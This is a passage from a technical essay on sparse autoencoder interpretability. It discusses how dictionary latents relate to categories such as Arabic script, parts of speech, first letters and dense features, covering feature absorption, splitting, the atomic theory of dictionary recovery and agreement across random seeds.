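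The choice of cut-off matters because there is no real gap between members and non-members in the latent's values. In the table, raising the cut-off from 1 to 5 drops 300 tokens, 236 of them Arabic. If no tokens fell between 1 and 5, every cut-off in that range would select the same set. So the latent can be an excellent detector of a category with sharp boundaries even though its own values have no natural boundary.

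Some units have more than one boundary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit that takes one value outside a list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. A single cut-off would merge two of these cases. The paper argues that even a perfect on/off match between a unit and a concept isn't enough to understand the unit. We also need to explain how strongly it fires, or show that the strength doesn't matter.

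### Why the strongest examples aren't enough

A latent's label usually comes from its strongest examples, where precision tends to be highest. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, sorted one latent's activating examples into ten groups by activation strength. In the top seven groups, the latent seemed to fire inside explanatory comments in Python programs. The weaker examples came from many kinds of text.

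Bricken and colleagues found the same tendency in a blind test in which one of them rated how well an interpretation fitted examples from across each unit's full range of activations. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, but the interpretations of latents fitted weaker activations less well than stronger ones. They suggested that a latent might be at a slight angle to the feature it is supposed to represent.

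To see how an angle could do this, suppose features have strengths of up to 10, and a latent's direction has an inner product of 0.9 with the Arabic feature and 0.3 with a Hebrew one. Arabic text can then give the latent a value of up to 9, while Hebrew text alone can give it at most 3. Every example above 3 is Arabic, and those below are a mixture. Someone who read only the top examples would have no reason to doubt the label.

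A label that fits a neuron on one dataset can also fail on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), the study of random directions, describes a neuron whose strongest examples in one dataset suggested song titles. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, its strongest examples had nothing to do with songs.

The strongest examples also don't show what the latent misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fired, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also made the latent fire. They ran this test on a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at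 most a fifth.

The misses don't seem to be due to badly written texts. Human judges who didn't know each text's source rated 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger the latent as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Most of the latents did well, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded almost 80% of their original sample because the latents were too rare or often didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Misses could therefore be more common than these figures suggest.

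If a latent labelled "harmful requests" fires on only some harmful requests, studying it shows how the model handles those requests, but not necessarily how it handles the others.

### Parts of speech

Arabic script can be identified from its characters alone, but a word's part of speech also depends on how the word is used. "Drink" is a noun in "the drink" and a verb in "to drink". In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 parts of speech in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Their data was GUM, a collection of 14,353 English sentences with a grammatical label for each of about 252,000 words and punctuation marks.

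The classes include open ones, such as nouns and verbs, which easily gain new words, and closed ones, such as prepositions and pronouns, which rarely do. The researchers analysed each class in three steps:

1. Train a classifier to separate the class from everything else using the latents' values. This is called probing, and it tests whether the information is there.
2. Rank the latents by how much they count in favour of the class. The study calls this their salience.
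3. Go down the ranking until at least one of the chosen latents fires on 95% of the words in the class. This share is the group's coverage, and the number of latents needed is the size of the group.

The classifiers did well for most classes, but no class corresponded to a single latent. The noun classifier gave some weight to 10,043 latents, although the top 34 were enough for 95% coverage. The next table shows some group sizes and results on held-out sentences.

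| Class | Latents in the group | Share of the class on which its group fires | Other groups that also fire, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 34 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Verb | 52 | 95% | 2.2 |
| Adjective | 81 | 94% | 2.2 |
| Adverb | 72 | 96% | 3.5 |
| Interjection | 38 | 92% | 9.0 |
| Preposition | 16 | 98% | 1.8 |
| Pronoun | 20 | 97% | 3.3 |
| Determiner | 11 | 98% | 1.8 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 98% | 2.8 |

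The last column follows from the study's measure of distinctiveness. If M(c, c′) is the share of words in class c on which the group for class c′ fires, then

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ_c′ M(c, c′)

D is 1 if words in the class trigger only their own group, and about 0.06 if they trigger all 17 groups equally often. The average was 0.27, so a typical word triggers its own group and two or three others.

Groups for open classes had between 34 and 81 latents, and those for closed classes had between 4 and 28. Bondielli and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding from this that the network represents conjunctions more compactly than adjectives. English has only a few coordinating conjunctions, such as "and", "or" and "but", so a handful of latents that each respond to one word could cover the class without representing conjunctions in general.

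The sizes also depend on the layer. The figures above come from layer 30, near the model's output. At layer 2, nouns needed fewer latents than prepositions (12 versus 71), the reverse of layer 30.

The groups work badly as simple detectors. The researchers wrote short test sentences such as "There is a dog" and "I see the dog", and counted a word as belonging to a class whenever any latent in that class's group fired on it. Average recall was 94%, but precision was only 19%, so about four in five assignments were wrong. Some of the errors came from latents that respond to whatever word comes first in a sentence. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence beginning with "I", the latents that had fired on "I" fired on the "1" instead.

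A classifier can still do much better than the simple rule with the same latents. The groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of them shared by two or more classes. A single classifier that used only these 498 assigned 89% of held-out words to the correct class. With 498 latents chosen at random from the rest of the dictionary, accuracy fell to 23%. Unlike the simple rule, the classifier weighs all the latents together, including how strongly each one fires. The pattern across the latents therefore gives much more information about a word's class than whether a particular group is active.

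The classifier may still depend largely on the identity of the word. To test this, the researchers assigned each word a random class and trained another classifier on those labels. It reached 54% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real labels, and they concluded that word identity plays only a minor role.

I'd put more weight on another of their comparisons.

A classifier trained on the model's embeddings, which represent each token before the network has used any context, also reached 88%. The latents near the end of the network were therefore no better at this task than information about the word alone. The classifier may have done more than memorise a list of words, since similar words have similar embeddings. But the result leaves open whether the latents represent how a word is used, which determines whether "drink" is a noun or a verb.

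A classifier that used the raw activations from the same layer did slightly better, at 92%. This is a common result. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues discuss a study of 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers trained on latents didn't outperform those trained on raw activations. They point out that an autoencoder's copy of an activation can't contain more information than the original. They think autoencoders are more useful for finding categories that nobody thought to look for.

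### Is a group of latents one category?

A large dictionary makes it easy to find a group of latents that matches a category. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found such groups for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Their method picks the latent that best matches a label such as "striped belly", sets aside the images that latent covers, and picks another latent for the rest. It stops when adding a latent no longer improves the F1 score. One latent might respond to stripes and another to bellies, with neither matching the label well alone.

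These groups matched people's labels better than single latents did. But even an untrained autoencoder scores higher when it has more latents, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted its score from the trained one's. They also made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching group switched on or off as it should. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but do worse on this test. Some of the extra latents probably matched things that merely accompany the category.

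The latents in a group should have more or less interchangeable effects on later layers if the group is one category for the network, as in Quine's scientific sense of similarity. Bondielli and colleagues did not change any latents, so their study can't show whether nouns are one category for Llama in this sense.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) gave the small model Pythia-70M phrases such as "the men in the park", which call for a plural verb. When they removed the latents that mark plural nouns, the model produced singular verbs such as "is" and "has". Adding those latents to singular nouns made it produce plural verbs. They found similar results in two larger models.

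More latents marked plural nouns than affected the verb, so matching latents to plural nouns would give a researcher a larger group than the one the network uses for verb agreement. The extra latents may serve other purposes or none. A set of latents can therefore act as one category for one task but not for another.

Latents for singular nouns had a weaker effect than those for plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model mostly marks the plural and treats nouns without that mark as singular. The network seems to have one category and a default, whereas people think of singular and plural as two equal categories. If so, the singular nouns are grouped only by not being plural, as Quine's non-ravens are grouped only by not being ravens.

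The group of latents that fires for a feature may also change when other features are present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, first one at a time and then in pairs. The pairs rarely activated unexpected latents, but some latents that had fired for a feature alone did not fire when it was combined with another. A group identified from simple examples may therefore be only partly active in more complex ones, even though the feature is still present.

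### Latents that fire on everything

Many sparse autoencoder dictionaries contain latents that fire on 10 to 50% of all tokens, although the usual argument for sparse autoencoders assumes that each feature is rare. Such a latent can't represent a narrow category like Arabic script, and the examples that activate it often seem to have nothing in common. Researchers suspected that these "dense" latents were accidents of training, and some tried to get rid of them.

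Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. They took the directions of all the dense latents in one dictionary, removed everything along those directions from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents instead, the new autoencoder did learn dense ones. This is good evidence that the dense latents come from something in the model's activations.

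Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The two latents in such a pair are halves of a single scale, even though each looks like a category with its own members.

Sun and colleagues found several functions for dense latents:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting the next word.
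- Some affect how confident the model's prediction is, with little direct effect on which token it favours.
- Near the output, some raise or lower the probability of every next token that begins with a particular letter.
- In early layers, some respond to "meaningful words", a class that combines nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- One pair mostly represents the direction in which the activations vary most.

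The "meaningful words" are the open classes of parts of speech, except interjections. Whether a token belonged to this class predicted fairly well when many early latents fired. The score was about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Narrower classes, such as verbs, predicted firing less well. So the model may have a broad grammatical category that no single part of speech matches.

Another set of dense latents is harder to reconcile with fixed categories, because their meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a second model which topic the resulting text resembled. Its answer was unclear 4% of the time when it compared the text with examples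 from the same document, and 71% of the time when the examples came from other documents.

One explanation is that the model uses the direction as a temporary marker for whichever topic is current. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that the latents instead represent some abstract property that people find hard to describe. They also explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

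Quirke and colleagues tried to remove graded values by training sparse autoencoders whose latents could only be 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to interpret, but replacing part of the model with the binary version harmed the model's predictions more than replacing it with the ordinary version. The binary version also had more latents that fired extremely often, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. In the ordinary version, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired, the ordinary version was slightly easier to interpret. They suggest that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into the very frequent latents. If so, making most latents behave like categories just moves the graded information to other latents.

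## First letters of words: categories that split, vanish and return as the dictionary grows

The size of a dictionary affects which categories it contains. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons and found that a larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. They called this feature splitting. For example, one latent for base64 text split into one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

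A larger dictionary can also contain something new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the base64 case with a 2024 finding by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. Their larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

Latents can still be read as categories after they split, just as metals are still a category after a chemist has divided them into gold, iron and so on. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with one latent for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both latents identifies words that begin with L much better than a classifier that uses only one. Nothing is lost in this split, because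 a researcher can use either latent or both.

### A latent for S that misses "short"

Other latents lose members less noticeably. Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because the answers are easy to check and the model gets them right. After a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", Gemma outputs D for "dog". They trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations, then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the classifier's.

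The latents in every dictionary did worse than the classifiers. The letter latents had high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token, and low precision and high recall when many were active.

One latent fires on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A second latent fires on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT".

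The second latent carries the information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

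Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They found it in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and more often in dictionaries with more latents or with fewer active at a time. Their count is probably too low because it includes a word only if the letter's own latents don't fire at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. This misses cases where the letter's main latent fires weakly or where the effect is spread over several other latents.

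The main latent picks out words that begin with S, except those that activate their own latents instead. Anyone who read its strongest examples would name it "starts with S", since that fits nearly all of them, but the name leaves out the exceptions. These depend on which words happened to get latents, so the latent is a poor candidate for a natural kind, even though "starts with S" is a sharp category.

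### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove with two features that absorption lowers the loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". Both have length 1, they are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. Every input with the second feature also has the first. The proof considers a family of autoencoders with two latents, where δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

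z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂) · h), with decoder direction f₁

z₂ = ReLU(f₂ · h), with decoder direction f₂ + δf₁

For any other word in S, the activation h is f₁. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, and the copy is f₁, as it should be. For "short", h is f₁ + f₂, so z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1. The copy is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the sparsity penalty on "short" is λ(2 − δ), which is lowest at δ = 1, where the S latent does not activate. If 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other words starting with S, the average penalty falls from 0.30λ without absorption to 0.25λ with full absorption.

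This calculation allows the second decoder direction to be longer than 1, which most designs don't. If its length is fixed at 1, the absorbing latent has to fire at √2 to compensate. The penalty on "short" is then about 1.41λ with full absorption and 2λ without, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less.

Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, it recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower feature was present, as the proof predicts.

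Absorption was only partial when the data were less tidy. When the broader feature's strength varied somewhat, its latent fired at 0.22 if both features had strength 1, and not at all if the broader feature was at 0.75. When the narrower feature appeared without the broader one 5% of the time, the broader latent fired at 0.67 if both were present, which is still lower than it should be. Absorption also occurs with TopK, which has no sparsity penalty, presumably because a latent that doesn't fire frees one of the k places for another latent.

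"Short" always starts with S, just as the tone e in Carnap's chords always occurs with c. Quasi-analysis keeps the whole class of sounds with c and loses e, the dependent property, whereas the autoencoder finds "short", the dependent property, but leaves it out of the broader class of words starting with S. No method could recover e from Carnap's list, but a linear classifier with labelled examples can find the S in "short". The autoencoder misses it because of its training objective, which a researcher can change.

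### The case against canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary could contain the canonical units of a network. In their definition, a canonical set is unique and complete, and its units are atomic, meaning that they can't be divided into smaller ones. The researchers tested completeness and atomicity, mainly on eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

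One test of completeness is to add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, that information was already there and is now counted twice. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, latents tended to lower the error when their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary.

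The 1,536-latent dictionary has 657 such latents when compared with the 768-latent one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's average error is 3.29 where this latent is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rises where the latent is active, but by half as much.

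Some latents in larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with circles, squares and triangles that can each be red, green or blue. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every case with two active at a time. With room for nine, the autoencoder can have a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations, although colour and shape are the more basic properties.

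To look for such combinations, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, as if each direction were an activation. It had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the direction for "Albert Einstein" into components for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked that latent out of five options 73% of the time. The components also resembled latents from smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2.

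Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits the task. This is close to the conventionalist view of kinds.

The error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 to 1.14 when the number of latents doubled to 98,304, which is evidence against completeness. The evidence against atomicity is weaker, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Some of the remaining variation may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. If so, the Einstein direction contains something besides the shared components. Also, not every component is part of the concept. For example, the latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

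### The atomic theory

In 2026 Peng and colleagues replied that dictionaries would behave in much this way even if a network did have a fixed set of basic features. They call these features atoms. Their theory starts from a single postulate, that for every input x

f(x) = Az(x)

The matrix A has M columns of length 1, one for each atom's direction. The list z(x) contains the M strengths, none of them negative and at most K above zero. There is also a fixed positive number γ such that, for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

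‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

This is the linear representation hypothesis together with the earlier condition that no set of 2K directions is nearly dependent.

The first theorem is about uniqueness. Suppose another dictionary meets the same kind of condition and reproduces every activation exactly, with m directions and at most k active at a time. If the atoms occur in rich enough combinations, then:

- k is at least K.
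- If m is smaller than M, k is at least 2K.
- If m = M and k = K, the dictionary is the atomic one, apart from the order of the columns.

So a smaller vocabulary is possible only if some descriptions become at least twice as long. The theorem doesn't restrict dictionaries that have more than M directions and use K or more at a time.

The richness condition requires that every set of K atoms has inputs whose active atoms all belong to that set. The strengths of those atoms must vary so much that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the inputs. For example, if K is 2 and the two atoms represent tennis and England, there must be texts about only tennis and England, in infinitely many different proportions.

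The proof for m = M and k = K is easiest to see when K = 2. Texts about tennis and England fill a plane. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, and a pair that doesn't span this plane covers at most one line in it, so some pair must span it. Another pair must span the plane of tennis and cats. The two planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the direction the two pairs share must be tennis.

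Richness also rules out the nine coloured-shape latents. A "blue square" latent has a fixed ratio of blue to square, so it works if every blue square is equally blue, but it can't describe both a pale blue square and a deep blue one.

But real text almost certainly doesn't meet the richness condition. The condition fails whenever one feature implies another, because any set of atoms that includes "short" but not "starts with S" has no inputs where "short" is active. It also fails if two features exclude each other, such as starting with S and starting with T. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to first letters, where absorption causes trouble.

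### What a dictionary that is too small can recover

The second theorem, called the recovery principle, is about dictionaries with fewer than M directions that only approximate the activations. It assumes the following:

- Exactly K atoms are active in each input, and the dictionary also allows K.
- For any two atoms, each occurs without the other in at least some fixed share of its inputs.
- The strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, without piling up at particular values.
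- The dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m then recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C depends on neither m nor M. Recovery means that one of the dictionary's directions is close to aᵢ, and that one of its latents, with a suitable cut-off, fires on almost exactly the inputs that contain the atom. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the list of recovered atoms grows from the most common downwards.

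Peng and colleagues explain the idea with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better once each also appears alone.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If the share of inputs with the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows only as the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. In simulations with known atoms, trained dictionaries recovered a much larger share of them than the theorem guarantees.

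The recovery principle excludes hierarchies, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". A third theorem covers hierarchies in which atoms come in families of one parent and two children, and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. Let pᵢ now be the share of inputs that contain family i. If pᵢ is at least C · T(m/3), a dictionary of size m has latents that fire on the right inputs for all three atoms in the family. Here m/3 is rounded down, and T is computed over families instead of atoms.

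The directions of these latents can still be wrong, because for a parent i and a child j

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

(λ is just a number here, not the sparsity coefficient.) If λ is positive, the child's direction changes, but each latent fires on the same inputs as before.

A negative λ produces absorption. With λ = −1 and both strengths equal to 1, the parent's new strength is zero. Peng and colleagues avoid absorption by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. If the parent has strength 0.4 and the child 1, absorption would require the parent's latent to be −0.6, but latents cannot be negative. An absorbing dictionary would therefore make errors on such inputs that a dictionary with separate latents would avoid.

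So the theorem doesn't conflict with the proof by Chanin and colleagues, which assumes that both strengths are always 1 and that the loss includes a penalty on total activity. Peng and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, so any doubt is about the assumptions. In particular, nobody knows whether "short" is ever a stronger feature than "starts with S" in Gemma.

### Nine dictionary sizes

The theory makes three predictions that Peng and colleagues could test without knowing the atoms. Many latents in a small dictionary should recur in every larger one. Two dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for whatever is common in both texts. A large enough dictionary should have latents for both parents and children, even if the parents' latents were missing at intermediate sizes.

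They trained dictionaries on embeddings of about 90 million texts from two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The dictionaries came in nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents. Each text activated 32 latents in the four smallest dictionaries, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest. Matches had to meet the cosine threshold of 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner.

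| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries to match | Gemini directions found in all of them | Nemotron directions found in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 5 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 2 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

The figure of about 70% at size 4,096 is the most favourable of these results. At 32,768 the share is much lower, although each latent needs only two matches. But the number of persistent latents keeps growing, as the theory predicts. Persistent latents also tend to be the common ones. In a random pair of one persistent and one non-persistent latent from the 32,768, the persistent one fires on more texts about 80% of the time for Gemini and 90% for Nemotron.

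These results are hard to explain if larger dictionaries only split the latents in smaller ones. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. A standard method for sorting texts into separate groups instead produced smaller groups as the number of groups increased.

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of texts. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had matches across mixtures. For comparison, they used principal components, which are the directions along which the data vary most, each at right angles to the others. At most 15% of those matched, and usually about 1% did.

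That comparison is easy to beat, because when two principal components account for nearly the same amount of variation, a small change in the data can rotate both of them. Most pairs of mixtures also shared texts, since one mixture contained all the others. Only two of the ten pairs used entirely separate datasets: Wikipedia against everything else, and one random split.

The overlap between the two embedding models was smaller. Among the largest dictionaries, about 11,000 latents in one, or 8% of each dictionary, had a partner in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7 over the same texts. With a threshold of 0.5, the count was 27,000. The matches include trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities. Peng and colleagues suggest that some atoms may belong to human text in general and not to any single model, but an 8% overlap is limited evidence for that.

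### How the letter "a" disappears and comes back

The third prediction is again about first letters. Peng and colleagues gave the embedding models 200,000 common English words. For each first letter and each pair of initial letters, they looked for the single latent that best identified it, using the best cut-off. They did the same for cities in countries and continents, and for species at each level of biological classification. At every level of all three hierarchies, the best latents were, on average, most accurate at one of the two largest sizes.

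The best latent for words that begin with "a" first lost most of its members and later regained them. The table gives its recall in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" | Words in "ah" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 100% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

The dictionary with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each firing on 78–89% of its words. It had no good latent for words starting with "ah", and the "a" latent still fired on all of them. The direction of the "ab" latent was roughly 0.85 times the direction for "ab" in the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times the direction for "a", just as the latent for "short" included an S component. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had both the general "a" latent and the specific ones.

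Peng and colleagues explain this using pets as an example. Suppose every text about pets is about either a cat or a dog. If an autoencoder has only one latent for these texts, its best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, and the latent fires on every text about pets. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and neither latent fires on all the texts. With three, the autoencoder can have separate latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules.

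The third latent helps only if two latents can be active at once. If the autoencoder allows just one per text, the two mixtures remain the best solution however large the dictionary is. So the limit on active latents, rather than the size of the dictionary, may have made "a" disappear. The dictionary of 2,048 latents allowed 32 to be active, and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in smaller dictionaries too, the dip went away.

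This supports their view that splitting and absorption come from describing each input with too few active latents. It also means the return of "a" isn't good evidence for the effect of dictionary size alone. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the study by Leask and colleagues grew 128-fold while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, so the same limit may explain the combinations they found.

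However, K is unknown, and the best setting for one test can be worse for another. Allowing 128 active latents in the dictionary of 4,096 reduced the share of Gemini directions that recurred in all larger dictionaries from 73% to 59%. A researcher who sees a category vanish can allow more active latents, but has no independent way to tell how many is right.

The largest Gemini dictionary also had 114,762 pairs of latents that looked like parent and child, including chains such as food, potatoes, and hash browns. Peng and colleagues counted a pair only if the broader latent fired on at least roughly 70% of the texts on which the narrower one did. A parent could therefore fail to fire on up to about 30% of its child's texts, and some absorption may remain even in a dictionary this large.

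### Which latents are the atoms?

The latent for "transform" in the dictionary of 4,096, the one that fires on both mathematics and Autobots, is a molecule on this account. Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from those in the largest dictionary, adding one latent at a time until the remaining error was small. The result had 17 terms and a cosine of 0.975 with the original. The five largest positive terms were:

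| Latent in the largest dictionary | Weight |
|---|---|
| Transforms and transformation | 0.68 |
| The Transformers franchise | 0.20 |
| Change in general | 0.17 |
| Electrical transformers | 0.16 |
| Rotations, reflections and matrices | 0.06 |

Each of the five looks much more like a single category than the original does. But Leask and colleagues ran a similar decomposition in the opposite direction, breaking latents from a large dictionary into components that resembled latents from small ones. We can't tell which set of directions is basic from the fact that one can rebuild the other. Peng and colleagues treat the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the atoms, but the reconstruction doesn't test this assumption.

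Recurrence is better evidence, because there is no reason to expect accidental mixtures to reappear at size after size. But it depends on what counts as recurring, since a direction can recur even when most of its category is missing. The "a" latent at size 2,048 has a weight of 0.92 on the direction for "a" in the largest dictionary, well above the threshold of 0.7, yet it fires on only 24% of words beginning with "ab", while its partner fires on 95%.

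Peng and colleagues also matched latents by how closely their values correlated across texts, which is a closer test of whether the category recurs. By this measure, 60% of Gemini latents and 66% of Nemotron latents were persistent at size 4,096. These figures are lower than those for directions but still substantial. Some of the remaining variation is unrelated to size, since retraining with a different random seed also changes many latents.

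All of this evidence comes from embedding models, whose final output is one list of numbers for a whole text. No later layer uses that list, so these experiments can't show that a recurring latent affects a network's later computation, as the latent for "short" does in Gemma. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) compares dictionaries of 2,048 and 8,192 latents from a model that writes chemical formulas one symbol at a time. In early layers, the best matches between the dictionaries had an average cosine above 0.92, but fewer latents recurred in deeper layers, as one would expect if broad categories were splitting. The larger dictionary is only four times the size of the smaller one, so this comparison would miss a category that returns only in a much larger dictionary.

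The postulate may fail for properties that vary continuously. If every point on a curve had its own atom, neighbouring atoms would have almost the same direction, so their difference would be close to zero. That would violate the requirement that ‖Av‖ be at least γ‖v‖.

Peng and colleagues reply that a few atoms can produce a continuous shape if their strengths vary together in the right way. They embedded the 366 dates of the year and found that the values of twelve month-related latents were enough to recover the shape the dates form in the embeddings. We would see this result whether the months were atoms or the network stored the year as one continuous loop that the autoencoder had cut into twelve pieces.

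## One network, several dictionaries: whether retraining finds the same categories

Dictionaries of the same size can also end up with different latents if their training starts from different random weights. A number called the seed determines these weights. If a network has a single set of features and sparse autoencoders reliably find it, changing the seed should change the latents very little.

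### The same training with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, with only the random seed changed.

Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of the two dictionaries. The algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity, which can differ from matching each latent to its nearest neighbour. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because those cosines total 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the other matching. In practice, the two rules gave nearly the same results.

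Paulo and Belrose matched latents across the dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, and only 42% of latents met these criteria.

The similarities fell into two groups, so most latents either reappeared nearly unchanged or had no real counterpart. Paulo and Belrose call those without a counterpart orphans. Some orphans are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting when it fired. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to short runs of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary would probably have missed the country-name category.

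Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had none in any of the other eight.

### What affects the share

The figure of 42% depends heavily on the set-up. It was 30% for a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. On Pythia, agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at a time, and rose when they trained for longer. Agreement was higher among autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than among TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared, but those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU.

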